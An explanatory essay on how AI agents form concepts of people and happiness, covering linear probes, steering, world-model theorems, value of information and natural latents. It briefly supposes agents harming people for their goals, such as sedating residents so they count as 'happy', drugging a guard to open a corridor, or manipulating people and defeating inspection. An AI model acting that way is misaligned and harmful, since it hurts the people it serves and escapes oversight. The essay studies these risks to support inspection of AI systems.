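# How goal-directed AI systems form concepts of humans and happiness, and whether people can inspect them

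## What does it mean for an AI system to have a concept of a human or of happiness?

AI systems that work among people have to predict them. A program that drives a car or answers questions does better if it distinguishes internally between a person and a lamp-post, and between a pleased person and an annoyed one. In most current systems, these distinctions form as a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, adjusts to its training data, without a programmer writing them in. Afterwards they exist only as patterns of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how these networks work, look for the patterns, and philosophers of mind debate when one counts as a concept. The question matters in practice because people want to give AI systems goals that mention humans and their happiness, and want to check what those words correspond to inside the system.

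An AI system can have a concept of happiness without being happy, just as a doctor can recognise a migraine without having one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of that paper, grants that they do not claim Claude feels the emotions.

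### What a system predicts and what it pursues

Suppose designers train a care-home robot by rewarding it for completed rounds, in which it visits each room on a corridor, leaves water and tablets, and returns to its dock. The reward doesn't measure how the residents feel, but their feelings affect the rounds. A woman who wakes frightened when the door opens may stand in the doorway for ten minutes, but when she is in good spirits she takes her tablets at once. A robot that predicts these reactions will finish more rounds than one that doesn't.

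*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines what an agent predicts separately from what it is trying to bring about. The paper represents the agent's surroundings as a set of states and its options as a set of actions. A transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. A *world model* is any approximation of that function whose error stays under a fixed bound. A *goal* is a set of outcomes plus a condition on when the agent must reach them (now, at the next step, or eventually). Goals can be combined in sequence or as either-or pairs. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer. The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

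In the care home, the robot's goal is to eventually serve room 1, then eventually serve room 2, and so on until it reaches the dock. Its world model includes information such as the probability that the woman in room 4 will block the door if the robot enters while she is asleep. A robot whose goal was to cheer her up or to frighten her could use the same world model.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several different things called "world models", including video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. For a system that acts, the important part is predicting what would follow from each action.

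Goals depend on world models for the concepts they refer to, as Del Rivo points out in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship paper mainly about whether artificial general intelligence would come to think in categories unlike ours. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips needs paperclips in its model of the world, or its goal refers to nothing. Likewise, a robot whose goal is happy residents needs a concept of happiness. But a robot that makes rounds may have an excellent concept of happiness, and use it every morning, without happiness being part of its goal.

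### Concepts and ontologies

Richens and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, but a care-home robot observes only part of it. Its sensors tend to record a woman humming, an empty plate, and a quick hand reaching for the tablets on the same mornings. Her mood would explain this pattern. It is a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model infers to explain what it does observe.

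*Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a paper on language models, defines a concept as a latent variable behind a text, each of whose values matches an attribute that people can interpret, such as tense, sentiment or topic. That definition is sensible for extracting readable concepts, but it requires concepts to be interpretable by people, and we want to find out whether a machine's concepts are. Under a looser definition that leaves this open, a *concept* is an internal state that sorts cases (happy or not, human or not) and that the system uses to predict or act.

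A system's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. Besides doors and corridors, the robot's ontology might contain residents, or it might instead contain slow obstacles that sometimes accept tablets. In the second case, the robot could do its rounds fairly well without a concept of a human.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The place to look for a concept in a neural network is the *activation*, the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the usual view, in which the list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number, and directions in that space represent the distinctions the network needs. If an input's point lies far along a "furriness" direction, the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur.

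A *linear probe* tests for such a direction. Suppose that care staff have labelled several hundred mornings as "content" or "distressed". Researchers record the robot's activation h on each of them, leave the network itself untouched, and fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that

score = w·h + b

comes out positive for the content mornings and negative for the distressed ones. The product w·h means: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results. With a toy activation of three numbers, h = (2, 0, 1), weights w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −1, the score is 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe's answer is "content". For more than two categories, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) sets out, a matrix of weights produces one score per category and a further function turns the scores into probabilities.

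*Steering* changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets how far to push, and then lets the rest of the network run. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, v is the direction the probe found, scaled to length one so that α alone sets the size of the change. In the toy case, pushing by α = −2 along v = (0, 0, 1) gives (2, 0, −1), and the score drops to −1. If the robot then behaves as it does around distressed residents, say by waiting outside the door, the direction helps determine the robot's choices.

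Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from the network's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. They then added a vector to the activations to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The researchers could check those moves against the rules of Othello, but the same experiment is harder to interpret for happiness, which has no such rules.

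### When a pattern counts as a concept

An internal state must carry some information about a resident's mood to be a concept of her mood, so the concept must at least be decodable. Yetman measures this as mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H is average surprise. This is how much less surprising the internal state R becomes once one knows the feature z. Any value above zero counts as carrying information, which is a very low bar. To use Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printer's, but nobody uses that information to find their way.

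Using a more complex decoder doesn't make a test for a concept more demanding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues about translating between a network's states and the steps of an algorithm. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any large enough network that solves a task and meets a mild condition on its layers counts as carrying out any algorithm for that task. This is a good reason to keep probes simple. If a weighted sum can extract information from an activation, the network's later layers could plausibly extract it too.

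The reading must also carry over to new cases. Yetman cites an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who fitted probes to the activations of LLaMA, an early language model from Meta, on sets of true and false statements. The probes sorted the statements with accuracies between 72% and 97%, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They had detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones. A happiness probe fitted on one corridor could fail in the same way if the contented residents there happened to be the talkative ones and the probe learned to detect talkativeness. Beckmann and Queloz add that the state should be specific as well as sensitive, so a happiness state should respond strongly to contented people and only weakly, if at all, to people who are merely polite or sedated.

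And the state must affect behaviour. This demand is easy to skip, because a good probe looks so much like a discovery. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a signal in Gemma, a family of language models from Google, for whether earlier gains and losses were already settled or still only on paper. The signal was linearly decodable and generalised beyond the prompts that had served to find it, yet steering along it did not reliably change the model's risk-taking. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took an existing truth probe for another Gemma model and split the model's activations into separate features. Removing features on which both the probe and the model relied flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on managed 6%, and random ones 1%. So a probe can owe much of its accuracy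 to parts of the activation that the model hardly uses. (How far to trust probes in general is a larger question.)

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network may hold the same information in two places, and then disabling one of them changes nothing. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down from a grease fire and a lightning strike at once, and would still have burned down if only one of them had been prevented.

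### The word, the verdict and the fact

Geiger and colleagues list a further condition that is awkward to apply to happiness, which is that the state must be able to be wrong. Suppose a resident is miserable but smiles at the robot because her parents taught her to smile at visitors, and the score comes out positive. That score is wrong if the state represents happiness but correct if it represents smiling. Only other cases can show which one the state represents, because the score here would be the same either way.

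A positive score could reflect at least three things. The system may have learned how the word "happy" is used, including that residents say they're "quite happy" when they want to be left alone. It may have learned what people would call happy, so that it predicts which box a nurse would tick after watching the same scene. Or it may track whether the person is in fact happy, even on mornings when she fools the nurse. All three count, loosely, as having the concept of happiness. They agree on most mornings, so high accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of which one a system has. Cases where they may differ are more informative, such as the smiling woman and perhaps the silent man whom the staff record as low but who is enjoying his crossword.

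Some philosophers think a system trained only on text cannot get from a sentence to the thing it describes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models learn patterns in human language about the world, "not patterns in the world itself". Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another, which text does capture. The paper replies that human concepts get their roles partly from bodily experience and social practice, so a matching structure need not have a matching meaning. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. The paper's argument is strongest for a model that has encountered people only in writing, and weaker for the robot, which also observes plates, sleep and blocked doorways directly.

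Philosophers disagree about what it means to be "in fact happy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it. Calling someone happy in the second sense is a value judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as virtuous activity that benefit people whatever they feel. They also disagree about whether the state of mind is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole, or a person's overall emotional condition. A deeply distressed woman who keeps busy enough to have mostly pleasant days is happy on the pleasure account but not on the emotional one. A suffering artist who wholeheartedly affirms her life is happy only on the judgement account.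 The entry uses a borrowed phrase, "mongrel concept", for this mix of meanings. Staff who label mornings for a probe will have some mixture of these accounts in mind, probably without knowing which.

The concept of a human is more settled for typical cases, but people disagree about embryos and about bodies that machines keep breathing after brain death. The robot also has to classify more everyday cases, such as a voice on the telephone, a face on the television, or the doll that a resident with dementia looks after as her child.

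### Del Rivo's three questions

Del Rivo divides the subject into three problems and warns that some of the terms differ from other writers' usage. The *ontology explanation problem* asks what it means for an agent to have an ontology, which includes asking what concepts, meaning and truth are. Probing a network, testing it on new cases and steering it give a working answer for single concepts. Anyone who reports finding a concept of happiness inside a network relies on an answer of this kind, whether or not they state it.

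The *ontology specification problem* is to determine which ontology a given system has. This means finding out whether the ontology includes "human being" at all, and which categories the system uses on a particular occasion, such as when it predicts what a person will do. We mostly learn other people's ontologies by asking, which works if they are honest, have a language and roughly share our ontology. With a dog, we watch and guess. Interpretability might let us look inside a system instead, though Del Rivo acknowledges that the idea may be incoherent, the engineering may be too hard, or an uncooperative system may defeat the method too easily.

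The *ontology identification problem* is how to give a system a particular ontology. This includes both loading a concept such as "person" and keeping it in place as the system learns. We might also want to keep some concepts out. Del Rivo imagines an agent restricted to the categories of fundamental physics, so that it would struggle to model human psychology and use that knowledge to manipulate people. A care-home robot like this would be worse at its rounds, but also worse at identifying residents it could persuade to skip breakfast.

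## Why would an agent with another goal need an accurate concept of people?

A robot that models residents as slow obstacles loses time on its rounds. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to calculate how much. It rates an action by its *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Information has a value on the same scale because an agent that knows more can choose better.

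### What a guard's mood is worth

Suppose a delivery agent's only goal is to get parcels across a building. The shorter route is through a corridor with a guard. If the guard is in a good mood, he lets the agent through and it delivers 10 parcels that day. If he is in a bad mood, he turns it back and it delivers none. The two moods are equally likely. If the agent takes the longer route by the loading bay, it delivers 6 parcels whatever the guard's mood.

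An agent that doesn't know the guard's mood can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 parcels from the corridor, so it goes round and gets 6. An agent that can tell the mood before it sets off takes the corridor on good days and goes round on bad ones, and can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Knowing the guard's mood therefore gains the agent an average of 2 parcels a day, even if it doesn't care about him.

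In general, write s for the unknown fact, o for what the agent observes, a for its action and U(a, s) for the payoff. Then

value of information = Σ_o P(o) max_a Σ_s P(s | o) U(a, s) − max_a Σ_s P(s) U(a, s)

The part before the minus sign is the expected best payoff when the agent sees o before it chooses, and the part after it is the best expected payoff without looking. If looking doesn't itself lower the payoff, the difference is never negative. The agent could ignore what it saw and act as it would have without looking, which on average gives the same payoff as not looking. Choosing the best action for each observation does at least as well. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of this argument in 1967. The argument fails if looking itself lowers the payoff, for instance because the guard resents being watched.

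The value of reading the guard's mood also depends on accuracy. Suppose the agent judges the mood from the guard's face and is right with probability q, whether the mood is good or bad. After a smile, the corridor is worth 10q parcels on average. At q = 0.6 that is 6 parcels, the same as going round, so the reading gains the agent nothing. Above 60% accuracy, every improvement adds value, because the reading is worth 5q − 3 parcels, or one parcel at 80% and two at 100%.

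This agent's interest in the guard is *instrumental*, meaning that his mood matters to it only as a means to something else. An agent with a *final* interest would value his good mood for its own sake. Agents of both kinds can behave alike for a long time, until circumstances change. If the building swaps the guard for a keypad, the delivery agent has no further use for his mood. On a bad day, cheering him up would bring in 4 extra parcels, so the agent would go to up to 4 parcels' worth of trouble to do it. It would go to the same trouble to send him to sleep, if that opened the corridor as well. (Whether an agent that understands someone's happiness would come to pursue it is a separate question.)

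### Could an agent do well without a model?

An accurate concept of the guard therefore helps the agent, but a capable agent might not need one if it can rely on good habits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

People who disagree with Brooks can cite the *good regulator theorem*, but it proves less than the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper claims, which is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the proof establishes only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function can be trivial. For example, a delivery agent that goes round the guard every day, whatever he is like, would count as a "model" of him.

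The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues is much stronger. It shows how accurate a world model an agent's behaviour must contain, given how well the agent performs, regardless of how it was built or trained. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

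Competence has two measures, a maximum goal *depth* n and a *failure rate* δ. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach in order. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, if an ideal agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one succeeds at least 72% of the time.

### Reading the model out of the choices

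An agent's competence across many choices can reveal the probabilities it uses. In the delivery example, when the detour is worth 6 parcels, an agent that knows the chance P of getting through takes the corridor whenever 10P is more than 6. That choice shows only whether P is above 0.6. If the detour's worth varies from 1 parcel to 9, the point at which the agent switches to the detour shows P to within a tenth. An agent that makes all those choices well must have P encoded in it somewhere.

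Richens and colleagues do this with goals instead of payoffs. To extract the chance that the guard waves the agent through, pick a number of attempts, say 10, and a threshold k. Then hand the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- *Few*: turn left first, then approach the guard 10 times and get through at most k times.
- *Many*: turn right first, then approach the guard 10 times and get through more than k times.

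The turn only commits the agent to one branch. The experimenter records the turn, raises k by one and repeats the test, without needing to watch the agent approach the guard. At low k the agent turns right, and at some higher k it switches to left.

Suppose the true chance of getting through is 0.7. The chance of getting through more than 6 times in 10 attempts is then 65%, so at k = 6 an optimal agent turns right. The chance of more than 7 is only 38%, so at k = 7 it turns left. The estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, or 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A worse agent may switch at the wrong point, but it will still be close. Even with a failure rate of 0.5, an agent in the ten-attempt case has to switch at 6, 7 or 8, because switching anywhere else would mean choosing a branch with less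 than half the chance of the other.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. Theorem 1 bounds the error of each recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening turn adds one. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.17 at depth 21 and about 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 may manage only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its error bound is still 0.05 if it maintains that level up to depth 2,001. An agent can therefore fail at most long plans and still need an accurate model.

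Agents that make only short plans don't need an accurate concept of people. Theorem 2 covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. If the guard treats the agent the same way whatever it does, every action is equally good, and the agent's choices look the same whether he lets it through 5% or 95% of the time.

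Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and a simplified version of the algorithm used only their choices. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10, and fell to 0.031 for the most experienced ones on much deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ, but the recovered models were still good on average. The experiment is weaker evidence against Brooks than it appears, because these agents were designed to plan with explicit world models. It shows that the algorithm can recover a model, but not that an agent built without one would form one.

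### Hidden moods and random choices

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but an agent can't directly see a guard's mood. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both this assumption and the requirement that the agent not choose randomly.

The estimate is less precise if the agent can randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the error bound grows from about 0.05 to about 0.08. The failure rate also has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between *few* and *many* always gets at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choice reveals nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting through r times in a row and failing s times in a row.

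The result on hidden states is odder, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without ever finding out that it has. With no time limit, wandering at random satisfies the agent's branch as well as any other strategy would, so the first turn is the only decision that requires knowledge.

Cifuentes points out that if the goals are about observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. This matters for moods, because engineers usually have to score an agent on something that a sensor records. An agent can't do well at "find the guard in a good mood ten times" without knowing how his moods change. But for "get a green light at the barrier ten times", it needs to know about green lights, and about moods only so far as they affect the lights.

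An agent with another goal can still need to know quite a lot about people, as a theorem about memory in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions, and only its average performance over the bets counts. Suppose the guard looks exactly the same on two mornings. An hour earlier, the agent heard him laughing on the phone on the first morning and shouting on the second. The chance of a green light is 80% after the laughter and 20% after the shouting. If the agent's memory is in the same state on both mornings, it has to bet the same way on both. It then wins half its bets when it could have won 80%, which is a loss of 37.5% of the achievable success. To avoid this loss, it must remember something from the phone call.

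Of these results, this one comes closest to a concept of mood, meaning an internal state that the agent infers from earlier evidence, remembers while the guard's face doesn't show it, and uses to predict what he will do. But Nayebi's theorem requires only a state that distinguishes the two kinds of morning. That state might record only that there was shouting, without representing what shouting indicates about the guard.

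### New goals and new circumstances

An agent that has learned only "shouting means refusal" will do well until something else makes the guard shout. Similarly, if the guard usually hums on good days, the agent may learn to rely on the humming. If the building's managers then start playing music in the corridor, he may hum along all day, whatever his mood. To handle this change, the agent has to know that the guard's mood causes both the humming and the waving through, and that the humming has no effect on the barrier.

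Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this for an agent that knows how its environment has changed and has to do well immediately, without practice. If the agent manages this across a large enough family of changes, its choices determine a causal model of which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The model covers every variable that affects the agent's payoff, including those the agent can't see. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To sort them by risk from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

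Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues note that coping with new circumstances takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent could run many different errands past the same guard without knowing whether good moods make him hum or humming improves his mood, because both explanations can fit the same transition probabilities. The difference shows only when somebody interferes with the humming. People's smiles and polite phrases often don't match their moods, so an agent that meets enough such cases has a reason to model the mood behind the smile, while an agent that has only worked in one quiet corridor may not.

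The causal theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in their environment. The proof also covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't affect the things that determine its payoff. Diagnosis fits this condition better than deliveries do, because an agent that visits the guard forty times a day will affect the guard's mood. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper with that extension in its title.

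### Where people don't fit the theorems

The extraction proof requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but people change between visits. When the agent approaches the guard for the hundredth time, the guard remembers the previous ninety-nine. If we count his memories as part of the state, the same state never recurs. Some changes, such as retirement or death, are permanent, which breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. Nayebi's bets under hidden states don't require repeat visits, since each bet concerns a single stretch of the future.

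Richens and colleagues acknowledge another gap for rare events. Suppose the guard calls the police on 1% of approaches. With δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 21 is about 0.03, three times the probability of a call. At depth 201 it is about 0.01, still as large as the probability. An agent that competent could still treat the call as impossible. In a care home, a resident's panic attack might be such an event, too rare to affect the average round much but very important to the resident.

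The algorithm returns a table of numbers, which is not yet a concept. The table for the small test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, and somebody had to list the states before the algorithm could fill it in. Nobody has such a list for a guard. If someone wrote one using the position of every muscle in his body, the table could be perfectly accurate without an entry for "mood" or "person". Richens and colleagues also claim only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A concept must be something the agent uses to predict or act.

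An agent with limited memory can't store a table like this, so it has to group situations, and "he's in a good mood" is an efficient way to group thousands of postures and tones of voice. But the theorems don't show which groupings an agent will choose, or whether two agents would choose the same ones.

### Differences that don't matter to the goal

Information has no value to an agent that would do the same thing whatever it found out. This suggests which of a person's states the agent would group together. Suppose the guard has three moods instead of two. He lets the agent through when he is cheerful, and also when he is worn down, because he can't face an argument, but he turns it back when he is irritable. The agent delivers more parcels if it can tell when he is irritable, but it gains nothing by telling cheerful from worn down, because it takes the corridor either way. An agent with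 room for only two categories would do best with "lets me through" and "doesn't".

In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined this idea precisely and called it *value equivalence*. Their definition starts with a set of policies, which are ways of acting, and a set of value functions, which score how good it is to be in each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for every policy and value function in those sets, they give the same expected total for the next step's reward plus the score of the state it leads to. A planner that needs only those policies and value functions can use either model equally well. So a model that doesn't distinguish cheerful people from worn-down ones can be just as good for planning deliveries as one that does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* likewise says that a world model should capture only what helps with prediction and decisions.

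Adding policies and value functions makes the test stricter, so fewer wrong models pass it. If the agent plans a year ahead, and worn-down guards tend to resign and leave the corridor shut for a month, the agent does better if it spots a worn-down guard early and gives him some quiet days. So agents with many goals and long horizons have more reason to distinguish people's states the way people do. But as Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its goals don't depend on.

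The care-home robot has the same problem. One woman takes her tablets at once because she is content, another because she is sedated, and a third because she has learned that refusing gets her nowhere. A robot rewarded for completed rounds could put all three in one category, "no trouble", because they all take their tablets quickly. This category would usually match contentment, so researchers who probed the robot might label it "happy". If someone then gave the robot the goal of keeping residents in that state, sedation would count as success. To keep contentment and compliance separate, the robot would need some tasks in which they lead to different results.

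### Cooking with people

Experiments with human partners give some idea of how much an agent gains from learning about people. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by delivering soups. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, and others practised with an imitation of a human player trained on recordings of people's games. The agents that had practised with copies scored well with copies but much worse with people, who played differently. On the whole, the agents that had practised with the imitation human did better with people. Their only goal was to deliver soups, and a model of how people play helped them deliver more.

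In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without any human data. It practised with varied artificial partners, including half-trained ones that played badly, and people scored higher with it than with an agent that had practised with imitated human play. This weakens the lesson of the earlier experiment, because an agent may need only a model of partners who differ in skill and habits, not of humans in particular, to cook well with a person. In both experiments the score was a count of soups, so an agent had good reason to predict where its partner would step next but no reason to find out whether the partner was enjoying the game.

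## When must two minds share a concept?

Two robots can predict a care-home resident equally well and still represent her differently. Suppose one robot tracks two hidden quantities, her contentment and her alertness, and the other tracks their sum and difference. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both robots make the same forecast about her tablets every morning. But only the first has a single number for contentment. The theorems that recover a world model from an agent's choices recover only the probabilities, which are the same for both robots, so they can't show which representation a robot uses.

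The philosopher W. V. O. Quine discussed this problem in a 1975 paper on rival theories that fit all the same observations. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell treat it as the main obstacle to translating between minds, and ask when one agent can be sure of finding its own concept in another agent's model.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, had already proposed that the problem is smaller in practice than in principle. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, as described in *Natural Abstraction*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where he published much of this work, only a small summary of what happens inside most physical systems makes any difference far away. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. *Natural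 Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise wipes out the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse. An animal with quite different aims would ignore the hairs for the same reason.

Jenner and his co-authors also broke the hypothesis into claims that could fail independently. One is that most minds learn subsets of the same small stock of abstractions. Another is that this stock is roughly discrete, so minds that describe a gear will use its speed of rotation and its temperature rather than an arbitrary blend of the two. If that is right, the robot with the sum and the difference should be rare. A separate claim is that a general-purpose mind *can* learn any abstraction in the stock, as someone who has never seen snow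 picks up the concept after one winter.

The hypothesis matters to anyone who wants to inspect an AI system. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short research statement, points out that people express their values in their own abstractions, so a system needs sufficiently precise versions of those abstractions to act on those values. Interpretability also consists largely of translating a network's internals into terms that people use. If the hypothesis is false, a researcher who probes a system for the concept of happiness may be looking for a concept it doesn't have.

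In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth supported the hypothesis with the way babies learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. But there are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a learner with no expectations about which images belong together would need a label for every one. So babies must already have a good idea of what sort of thing a word could refer to. This is decent evidence that people share concepts with each other, but as Jenner and colleagues note, similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds. (Researchers have also measured how similar different neural networks are inside, which is more direct evidence.)

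### When translation is certain

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. These might be two parts of a room, or one room at two different times. Both agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Each agent's model also has a latent variable Λ, and the two latents may be completely different.

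Both latents do have to satisfy *mediation*, which means that they explain all the dependence between the observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of the same die, which may be loaded. Many sixes in one set make us expect more sixes in the other, but only because they are evidence that the die favours six. Someone who already knows the exact bias learns nothing about one set from the other, so the bias is a mediator.

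A latent satisfies *redundancy* if you can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a *redund*. Their example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bike.

A *natural latent* is both a mediator and a redund. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Every sizeable chunk of the gas has the same temperature, so we can measure it from any one of them. Once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk give us practically no information about the motions in a distant chunk, because collisions scramble the details.

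The main step in the proof is a theorem called "mediator determines redund". Take any mediator and any redund over the same observables, and suppose someone knows the mediator but is still unsure about the redund. Looking at X₁ would tell them the redund, since X₁ determines it. But X₂ determines it too, so they would also learn something about X₂. This is impossible, because X₁ gives no information about X₂ once the mediator is known. So the mediator must already determine the redund.

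If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, so any mediator Bob uses as his latent determines it. The converse is also true. Bob's latent could be a complete copy of X₁, which is trivially a mediator. Alice's latent is a function of that copy only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could instead copy X₂, so a guaranteed translation also requires that X₂ alone determine her latent, which makes it a redund. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee a translation if and only if her latent is natural.

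Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. If both are natural, each determines the other and they differ only in labelling, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. To find a human concept in a machine, an inspector needs only the one-way guarantee, with a person as Alice and the machine as Bob.

### Two batches of coin flips

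Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem allows for errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The majority side is nearly a redund, since both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A rough calculation agrees with this figure. The two batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 6%, and in those cases roughly one bit of uncertainty remains,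 so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. So a person who knows the coin's bias is at most 0.12 bits short of knowing the majority side, compared with a full bit for a person who knows nothing. A more careful calculation lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

The bias almost completely determines the majority side, even though the majority side isn't a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't explain why. So a concept that isn't a mediator can still be recovered from another agent's latent, as long as the concept is a redund and the other agent's latent is a mediator.

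### Trying the conditions on happiness

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss happiness, so this example only illustrates how their conditions might apply to it. The observables are a resident's face, words, choices and physiology, such as her pulse.

Her happiness doesn't account for all the dependence between these signs. Pain makes her wince and raises her pulse, even when she is cheerful overall. Her good manners affect both her smile and her "very well, thank you". A mediator would have to include pain, manners and medication as well as mood. An inspector may still be able to recover her mood from a machine's latent, as the coin example shows.

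The failure of redundancy is more serious, because people can fake smiles. Suppose she is happy on half of all mornings, and her face and her choices each match her mood nine times out of ten. Seeing either one then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her mood. The theorem limits the error to twice that, which is 0.94 bits out of a total of 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. A machine could use her face as its latent and be wrong about her mood one morning in ten. If her face and her choices each matched her mood 99% of the time, the error would be at most 0.16 bits, and the guarantee would be useful.

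When single observations are weak, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them. One roll of a die is weak evidence about its bias, but 500 rolls are strong evidence, so they treat 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each. A robot could likewise compare everything it saw before breakfast with everything it saw afterwards. Grouping works for dice because chance errors tend to cancel out. But if a woman smiles at every visitor out of politeness, a thousand smiles are hardly better evidence that she is happy than one. Grouping different kinds of evidence, such as her sleep, her appetite and what she says to her daughter, would help more because she is less likely to fake them all.

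"Human" comes much closer to meeting the conditions. It is nearly a redund, because a voice behind a door is normally enough to show that a human is there, and so is a hand on the door frame. The exceptions are cases like a voice on the telephone or a realistic doll. It isn't a mediator, because even among humans, deep voices tend to go with large hands.

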